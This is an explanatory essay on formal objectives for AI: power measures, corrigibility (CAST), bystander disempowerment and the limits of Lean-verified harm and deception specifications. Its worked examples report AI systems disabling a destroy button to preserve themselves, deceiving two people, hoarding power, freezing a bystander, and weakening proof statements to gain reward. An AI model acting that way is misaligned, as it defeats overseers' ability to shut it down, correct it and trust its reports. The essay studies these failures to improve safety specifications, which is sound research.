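Power is log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, where V(g) is the person's probability of reaching goal g if they try. Someone who can choose any of k goals and be certain of reaching it has log₂ k bits of power, the same as under empowerment. Setting ζ above 1 gives reliable outcomes more weight. If ζ is 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

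The two measures rank long menus differently. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. With ζ at 2, their power peaks at 2.4 bits, with a menu of 19 options. With 100 options, they pick the one they want only 17% of the time, and their power falls to 1.5 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment would keep adding options.

The assumption that people expect the worst from the AI is meant to give it a reason to make commitments. Suppose the AI can do task A or task B, and a person has two unlabelled buttons and can only press one at random. If the AI labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, the person can get the task they want, so their power rises.

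Heitzig and Potham tested a learning algorithm in one small grid world, where a locked door separated a simulated human from a goal. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal and was rewarded only for the human's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The objective can therefore produce a helpful plan with several steps, but this world contained nobody else whom the open door could harm.

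They worked out other situations on paper. In one, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the AI decides how often to ask for confirmation before it acts. It asks twice, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the delay. Their 2026 paper also counts the delay in the first round of questions, which reduces the best number of times to ask to one.

The mugs still score higher on the goal-based measure, because four goals that can be achieved with certainty give 2 bits whatever the goals are. Designers could give some goals more weight, but those weights would have to come from outside the measure.

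### Adding up power across people and time

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a list of desired properties and prove which formulas satisfy them. One of these properties, neutrality, requires that a person's power depend on how well they can attain their possible goals, not on which goals these are. The preference for the mugs therefore follows from an explicit axiom.

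For several people, the desiderata include that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one increases the total, and that adding an all-powerful person leaves it unchanged. They lead to the formula

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of each person),

where ξ sets how strongly the measure protects the weakest. With ξ at 1, two people who have 1 bit each have a total of 0. If one of them loses that last choice, the total is below 0 however much power the other gains.

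This protection weakens as the group grows. Three people with 1 bit each have a total of −0.58. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the total rises to −0.32, so the AI would accept the trade. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k other people, each starting from 1 bit, can never make up for one person's drop from 1 bit to 0 if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33, and the total would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power.

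Similar formulas combine power over time and across uncertain futures. The desiderata allow several options here, and Heitzig and Potham choose the formulas that favour steady and predictable power. The AI is then more likely to pick actions that lead to more long-term human power, but does not always pick the best one. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that fully maximised it could exploit the gaps. The 2026 paper contains no experiments.

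They also mention using the measure as a constraint, so that an AI could pursue another task provided that long-term human power never fell. This is closer to what a safety specification needs, but they warn that it might be impossible to satisfy. People often reduce their own power, for example by spending their savings or letting a deadline pass. A workable constraint would have to separate these losses from those the AI causes, which requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the AI had acted differently.

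### Requests that the AI would refuse

An AI that protects human power has a reason to protect itself if people depend on it. In one situation from the 2025 paper, a robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. A person can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help and fewer without it. If the buttons work, there is a 1% chance at each step that the person will pause the robot and a 1% chance that they will destroy it.

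In most such cases the robot enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. If the person could reach only about one goal without the robot's help, it disables both buttons. It enables the destroy button if the chance that the person will use it falls to 0.1% and the person could reach at least 92 goals alone.

This breaks the 2015 requirement that an agent have no reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. The robot also becomes less willing to accept a pause as people come to rely on it more, the situation that Carey and Everitt's caution condition rules out. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as though it might one day start acting at random, which would give it a reason to reduce people's dependence on it.

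The robot may also refuse a request in order to protect the person who made it. Suppose a person who can reach 100 goals asks for a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it would remove almost all the others. A robot with a discount factor of 0.99 hands it over only if the person's chance of taking it is below about one in a million per step. Many people would approve of this refusal, but the robot would apply the same reasoning to any irreversible choice that closes off other options, such as giving away a fortune, though less strictly when the loss is smaller. The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the person has thought carefully and knows what they want.

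The measure can also reward deception. In another example, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Chance that each person reaches their goal |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 each |
| One defects | 1 for the defector, 1/3 for the other |
| Both defect | 1/6 each |

Each of the two people does best to defect if the other cooperates, and to cooperate if the other defects. With accurate beliefs, one defects and the other cooperates. If the robot can make each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate. The robot prefers this result because power is more equal, so it misleads them both. This meets the causal-game definition of deception, and a system that had to satisfy both specifications would need a rule for which comes first. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people expect of one another and what the AI predicts they will do.

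Protecting human power also does not limit the AI's own. Suppose a robot opens boxes of switches, most of which only it can read. It hands over the switches that a person can use and keeps the rest, because handing those over would delay opening the next box. The person gains power with every box, and the robot gains more. Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people do not lose power. For an overseer, it matters whether the robot's objective stays as designed, because a later fault in it would lead the robot to use all the switches it kept for some other purpose.

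### Helping one person at a bystander's expense

Most proposals for AI that empowers people consider one person at a time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that serves one user while a bystander moves around the same space. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's empowerment over the next three steps, summed over an episode, is lower than it would have been under a reference policy.

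Effective empowerment is the information that a person's actions carry about later states, given how the person behaves. Empowerment in the original sense is the most information those actions could carry. Someone who always takes the same route has no effective empowerment, however many routes are open. The difference matters for a specification because an assistant could raise that person's effective empowerment by making them less predictable.

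The experiments used 400 randomly generated layouts on a 5 × 5 grid, with walls and movable boxes. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and others inferred the user's goal and helped with it. Neither objective mentioned the bystander. The assistants disempowered the bystander in these shares of the layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained to infer user's goal |
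|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more damage, but the ability to freeze the bystander for three steps made the goal-inferring assistant do much more. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the other assistant already models them as random and so has less reason to freeze the bystander.

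They also prove that an assistant disempowers the bystander if it helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough for the losses to exceed any gains elsewhere. This condition nearly restates the conclusion, but it ties the disempowerment to the assistant's choices. The experiments support this, because changing the objective changed the results on the same layouts.

The figures depend on the reference policy, here an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it would not help the user. A random assistant will sometimes move it, so the trained one counts as disempowering the bystander, even though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant at all. The reference may also explain part of the 27% in the last row. If the random assistant sometimes freezes the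 bystander, it sets a lower standard for the trained one.

One possible remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and note that there is no ground truth for the weights.

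### Empowering people to correct the AI

*CAST* (Harms, 2024), short for "corrigibility as singular target", applies the idea of empowerment to corrigibility. It proposes building an AI whose only goal is to keep its principal, the person it answers to, able to find and freely correct its flaws. Obedience, openness and acceptance of shutdown would follow from this goal. Harms argues against adding other goals, since they would give the AI a reason to resist corrections that interfered with them. Harms also hopes that a nearly corrigible AI would help people fix its remaining flaws.

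The formal version measures how much the principal's actions matter. Suppose Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. Her meals are worth 44.5 on average. If her orders followed randomly chosen tastes instead, her meals would be worth 13.3 on average. Her power is the difference, about 31, and it rises to about 57 if the servants always bring what she ordered.

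If the servants ignore Alice's orders, read her face and always bring her favourite, she gets pizza every time, but her power is 0. This is because the measure is calculated as if Alice acted on her own tastes while everything else, including her face, reflected different ones. A power of 0 matches the intuition that the manipulate-and-invert chatbot's users have no control over it, even though they get the right result.

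The random tastes come from a fixed distribution, so the AI can't raise Alice's score by making her actual tastes more random. But the measure doesn't discourage the AI from changing her tastes. Harms therefore multiplies the gain in power by the similarity between the principal's values under the AI's policy and the values they would have if the AI did nothing. Harms calls this factor too crude, because it would discourage the AI from discussing philosophy with a principal who might change their mind, or from protecting the principal against manipulation by others.

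In 2025, Harms found a worse flaw. The measure subtracts the value of the meals that Alice would get if she acted on other tastes, so the AI gains by making those meals terrible. Suppose that Alice always orders her favourite, and that the servants can read it from her face. They bring what she orders if it differs from what her face shows, and poison, worth −100 to anyone, if the two match. When the measure pairs her order with a face that reflects random tastes, they match a third of the time, so the average value is ⅔ × 80 − ⅓ × 100 = 20. In the subtracted term, the order and the face always match, so the value is −100. Alice's power is therefore 20 − (−100) = 120, compared with about 67 under servants who always obey. But in reality her order always matches her face, so she always gets poison.

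Arbital's article on utility indifference warned about this kind of error, a minus sign in front of something people value. Removing the subtracted term causes another problem, because an AI with unclear instructions would then pursue whatever most possible goals have in common, which might include gathering power. The original flaw went unnoticed for more than a year after publication. Harms now says the formal measure "failed catastrophically" and keeps it only as a cautionary example. Harms still favours the informal goal but doubts that developers could reach it by trial and error without a much better theory of how AI minds work.

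Harms also warns that a corrigible AI is very vulnerable to misuse. The measure counts only the principal's power, so an AI that helped its principal dominate everyone else would score well. Heitzig and Potham's total would penalise this, but their AI may refuse to be destroyed. Obeying one person conflicts with protecting everybody's options whenever that person orders the AI to take options away from others.

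Both proposals also have to account for an AI's ability to change what people want. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that human goals are unsettled and open to manipulation, and that a principled line between good advice and brainwashing is very hard to find. Heitzig and Potham's measure does not depend on a person's actual goals, so an AI could replace those goals without lowering the score, as long as the person could still reach as many possible goals as before.

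## What a machine-checked proof about these definitions would establish

A proof checker can confirm that a claim about harm done by a prescriber follows from its definitions, just as it can for a claim about the zeta function. AI models have recently made such proofs much easier to write. Two projects from autumn 2026 show what a checked guarantee about working software depends on.

### Two large proofs about software

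In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after such a theft.

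Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specifications and a mathematical description of what the processor does with each machine instruction. Lean cannot test whether the trusted lines are right, so people have to read them, but they are only about 1/250 the length of the proofs. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own.

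Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the other project, which covers compiled programs from 123 open-source libraries. Researchers at Anthropic and the company Theorem started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and look for failures. They turned each test's expected result into a theorem about every input under 64 MB, and Claude proved the theorems. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

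These proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean, according to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). That is roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions.

Both guarantees hold only under stated conditions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists those for the libraries, and *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), from the same outlet, lists those for Signal:

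| | Signal | Open-source libraries |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | A small program that uses libsignal to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages | 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB |
| Model of the computer | AArch64 machine code | A single-threaded program with fixed memory, on RISC-V and Linux |
| What it assumes or leaves out | Assumes properties of the basic cryptographic operations; leaves out key generation and the rest of libsignal | Leaves out multithreading, dynamic linking and hardware faults |

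The Signal team also tested its specification by putting two old bugs back into copies of the program and proving that each violated a security theorem. If the theorems had still held, the specification would have been too weak to exclude known flaws.

### Properties that people can agree on

Engineers could apply one idea of safety to 123 libraries because a crash is a fault in almost any program. A program that reads outside its own memory is faulty whether it decodes images or compresses files. Secrecy is more abstract, but cryptographers have agreed on precise definitions of it. Roughly, an attacker who sees an encrypted message should do little better than chance at telling which of two texts it contains.

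Agreement is harder to reach when a property depends on what the software is for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should work but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop that lets a customer use the same discount twice doesn't crash. Deception and harm are more like logic bugs than crashes, because a chatbot that misleads a user runs normally.

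A specification can be wrong even when people agree about what it should contain. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) examines a verified cryptography library made by Cryspen, which is in dispute with Symbolic Software. It reports that the formal specification for part of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, contained a wrong rounding constant. A proof that some code met this specification would have shown that the code computed the wrong thing. Anyone can check the constant against the published standard, but there is no published standard for checking a formal definition of harm.

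### How to read a Lean claim

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, lists four questions to ask when someone says that Lean has checked a theorem. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. In about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

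Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles. When he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so he borrowed a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. A reader should also ask which axioms the proof uses, because an extra axiom could assume the conclusion. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a comparison tool matched its statement to the one in Mathlib.

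In mathematics, a proof can be evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. Buzzard says the proof in Axiom's code is the strongest evidence that the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups are correct. If a definition had described one of the groups wrongly, the classification would probably have been false and therefore impossible to prove.

A definition of harm that mistakenly leaves out some harms usually makes "this system does no harm" easier to prove. A proof is therefore no evidence that the definition is right, and a surprisingly easy proof is a reason to suspect that it is wrong.

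### A harm theorem that every policy satisfies

The simplest kind of empty theorem has a hypothesis that nothing satisfies. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI tool that translated into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The tool made x a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false claim became provable.

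The formula for counterfactual harm can also become empty in a way that is harder to notice. In the finite model below, a context is what a prescriber knows about a case, and a patient's type determines how well that patient would do under each action.

```lean
import Mathlib
variable {Context Action Patient : Type} [Fintype Patient]

noncomputable def expectedHarm
    (prob : Context → Patient → ℝ)
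    (welfare : Context → Action → Patient → ℝ)
    (baseline policy : Context → Action) (c : Context) : ℝ :=
  ∑ p, prob c p *
    max 0 (welfare c (baseline c) p - welfare c (policy c) p)

def usualPractice (policy : Context → Action) : Context → Action :=
  policy

theorem never_harms
    (prob : Context → Patient → ℝ)
    (welfare : Context → Action → Patient → ℝ)
    (policy : Context → Action) :
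    ∀ c, expectedHarm prob welfare (usualPractice policy) policy c = 0 := by
  intro c
  simp [expectedHarm, usualPractice]
```

`expectedHarm` is the earlier formula averaged over patient types. Always giving treatment 2, the drug that kills patients who are allergic to it, has an expected harm of 0.1 relative to no treatment, as before.

The theorem at the end means that the policy's expected harm is zero in every context. This is true of every policy, including a prescriber that poisons every patient, because `usualPractice` returns the policy itself. The formula therefore subtracts each patient's welfare from itself, and the proof is a single instruction to simplify.

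Nobody is likely to openly define the default as whatever the AI system does, but this could happen by accident. Suppose a hospital defines the default as its current practice, and an AI system later takes over all the prescribing. Current practice is then whatever the system does, so the specification no longer rules anything out, even though nobody has edited it.

The code also doesn't require the numbers in `prob` to be probabilities. If they are all zero, every policy has zero expected harm against every baseline. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), which formalises a theorem about expected utility in Lean, defines a probability distribution with the two conditions missing here, that no number is negative and that they add up to 1. The phrase "for every context" covers only the contexts in the model. If the model has none for pregnant patients, the theorem does not apply to them.

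### A deception theorem about a target that never changes its choice

The code below applies the behavioural test of belief, which compares what a target does with what it would do after seeing the truth. The term `choice s none` is what the target does in setting `s` after hearing from the speaker, while `some true` and `some false` mean the target has seen the truth directly.

```lean
variable {Setting Choice : Type}

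def Believes (choice : Setting → Option Bool → Choice)
    (s : Setting) : Prop :=
  choice s none = choice s (some true) ∧
  choice s none ≠ choice s (some false)

def Deceives (intends isTrue speakerBelieves : Setting → Prop)
    (choice : Setting → Option Bool → Choice) (s : Setting) : Prop :=
  intends s ∧ Believes choice s ∧ ¬ isTrue s ∧ ¬ speakerBelieves s

theorem never_deceives
    (intends isTrue speakerBelieves : Setting → Prop)
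    (choice : Setting → Option Bool → Choice)
    (fixed : ∀ s x y, choice s x = choice s y) :
    ∀ s, ¬ Deceives intends isTrue speakerBelieves choice s := by
  rintro s ⟨_, ⟨_, differs⟩, _, _⟩
  exact differs (fixed s none (some false))
```

The hypothesis `fixed` means the target makes the same choice whatever it learns. By this test, such a target has no beliefs, so nobody can deceive it. The proof assumes nothing about the speaker, so the theorem covers even a speaker that lies in every setting.

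A careful reader will see `fixed` in the statement and ask whether real users are like that. But the assumption can also be built into the definitions, where the statement doesn't show it. Suppose the model describes an operator who can only acknowledge a report. `Choice` then has a single element, any two choices are equal, and the theorem needs no hypothesis. To notice the problem, the reader would have to check the list of the operator's options, which may be in another file.

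A reader of a Lean file therefore has to follow every definition down to the library and find out which facts about the system the proof uses, rather than read only the last line. The Signal team's method of restoring old bugs also works here. Before trusting a harm specification, its designers can prove that a prescriber who always gives treatment 2 violates it. For a deception specification, they can prove the same of the signaller who bluffs in the war game. Both theorems above would fail this check immediately. The check would not catch subtler errors, because a definition can be right in the cases its designers thought of and wrong elsewhere.

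### A utility theorem about agents with no preferences

Li's formalisation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains a nearly empty theorem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent acts as though it were maximising expected utility if its preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms. Li presents AI alignment as an application. Many corrigibility designs assume this kind of agent, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not define deception, harm, corrigibility or power-seeking.

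The continuity axiom normally applies when an agent strictly prefers lottery A to lottery B and B to lottery C. It requires some mixture of A and C to be better than B, and another to be worse. Li's version, both in prose and in Lean, also applies when the agent is indifferent between A and B.

Suppose an agent prefers a car to a bicycle, and let the certain car be both the best and the middle lottery in Li's continuity axiom. The axiom then requires the agent to prefer some gamble between the car and the bicycle to the certain car. The independence axiom requires it to prefer the certain car to every such gamble. So only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy both axioms as printed, and a utility function that gives every outcome the same value represents its preferences.

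The fix is to make two preferences strict. But a proof checker would not flag the original version, since theorems about indifferent agents can be valid. A test case would have exposed the problem, because no agent that prefers a car to a bicycle can satisfy all the axioms.

Even the repaired theorem covers only agents with complete preferences, so it does not apply to Thornley's neutral agents, which have no preference between runs of different lengths.

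### Between the definition and the concept

Two valid proofs can seem to disagree about harm. Treatment 1 harms nobody under the counterfactual definition but harms 16% of its patients under the actual-causation definition. Lean could verify both results without contradiction, because they use different definitions of the same word. According to Young, no specification of harm can close this gap.

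Developers might ask AI models to write the specifications as well as the proofs, but Tolmach and Klaus advise against relying on such specifications without review. They cite a study in which an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% of its statements were faithful to the originals. In another study, language models that judged AI-written specifications missed a quarter of the errors. An agent rewarded for completing proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statements it has to prove. These problems matter more when the system writing the specification is the one whose safety is in question.

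### Between the model and the world

A proof about a model applies to a real system only as far as the model matches it. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, it produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses. Tolmach and Klaus report that the model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, such formal models scored close to 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

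Engineers can narrow this gap by running the model and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results. In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. The description might have been wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results matched for 99.95% of the programs and that the other 850 or so were known edge cases.

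Nobody can run this comparison on a patient. Testing can support the part of a causal model that predicts recovery rates but not the part that distinguishes treatment 1 from treatment 2.

### Between the theorem and the trained network

Most of the theorems about corrigibility concern an ideal agent that maximises a stated objective. Holtman's agent, for example, always picks the best action for its reward function, and Nayebi's many-round guarantee allows only small errors in learning the five objectives. Proving these theorems in Lean would establish a guarantee about that ideal agent. The guarantee would not automatically apply to a trained network, because training does not reliably produce an agent with the intended objective.

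In principle, a proof could concern the network directly, since a network with fixed parameters is a program and its developers know every number in it. The software that runs the network is fairly ordinary, and a proof that this software never crashes would resemble Anthropic's library proofs and depend little on the parameters. But whether the network's answers mislead people depends on all the parameters together. A leading model has an enormous number of them, and they have no structure that a proof could easily follow, such as the functions, loops and reasons for each step in a program written by people.

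Someone would also have to define which inputs count as asking about the software tests and which outputs count as claiming that the tests passed. The Signal specification doesn't need these definitions, because it describes keys and messages as data without interpreting what users write.

### Can proofs make AI safe in the physical world?

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that formal verification depends on fully specified rules, which physics, chemistry and biology do not have. Even with such rules, software would struggle to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about an AI system that acts in the world. Proofs have become easier to produce, but this objection would apply even if they took no effort.

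People who favour guaranteed safe AI can reply that a certificate needs a good enough model of the world, not a complete one. The guarantee from Dalrymple and colleagues already allows for a chance that the model is wrong at each step. If that chance is one in a million, the guarantee is still about 99.9% after 1,000 steps.

This reply works for many physical limits because engineers can measure the model's error, such as how often a robot arm's model mispredicts the arm's position. It fails for counterfactual harm unless people are willing to assume the error rate, because nobody can measure how often a model is wrong about what would have happened to a patient under another treatment.

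Proofs can also cover the software around an AI system. Suppose a prescribing network's orders pass through a small program that refuses any dose above a legal maximum. Engineers could prove that the pharmacy never dispenses more than the maximum, whatever the network outputs. Like `never_harms`, this theorem holds for every policy, but it is not empty, because it would be false without the program that checks the dose. The theorem does not require a definition of harm, but it also does not prevent the network from choosing the wrong drug at a legal dose.

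### What undecidability rules out

Nayebi proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility. The same kind of argument shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever crash. Yet Claude proved that programs from 123 libraries, which were not written with such proofs in mind, do not crash under the stated conditions. The impossibility result rules out a single method that works for every program, including those constructed to defeat it, but developers need a proof only for the program they intend to use.

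They can also choose a program that is easy to prove things about. The operating-system kernel seL4, which Tolmach and Klaus cite, has about 8,700 lines of C code. It has a machine-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification requires, and experts took years to write that specification.

A safety rule could require developers to supply a proof and treat a system without one as unsafe. Such a rule would reject some safe systems. For example, Anthropic published specifications for some libraries that it could not prove correct, but the missing proofs do not show that those libraries are faulty. If the rule required a proof about deception or harm, it would currently reject nearly all trained networks.

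A narrow version of obedience is more promising. Engineers could try to prove that when an operator sends a stop signal, the computer running an AI agent halts the agent's processes within a second. This is a property of ordinary software, and the proof would not need to mention the agent's goals. It would cover part of Carey and Everitt's obedience condition for a single computer. It would not cover copies or subagents running elsewhere, or show that the operator knows when to send the signal or that stopping is harmless.
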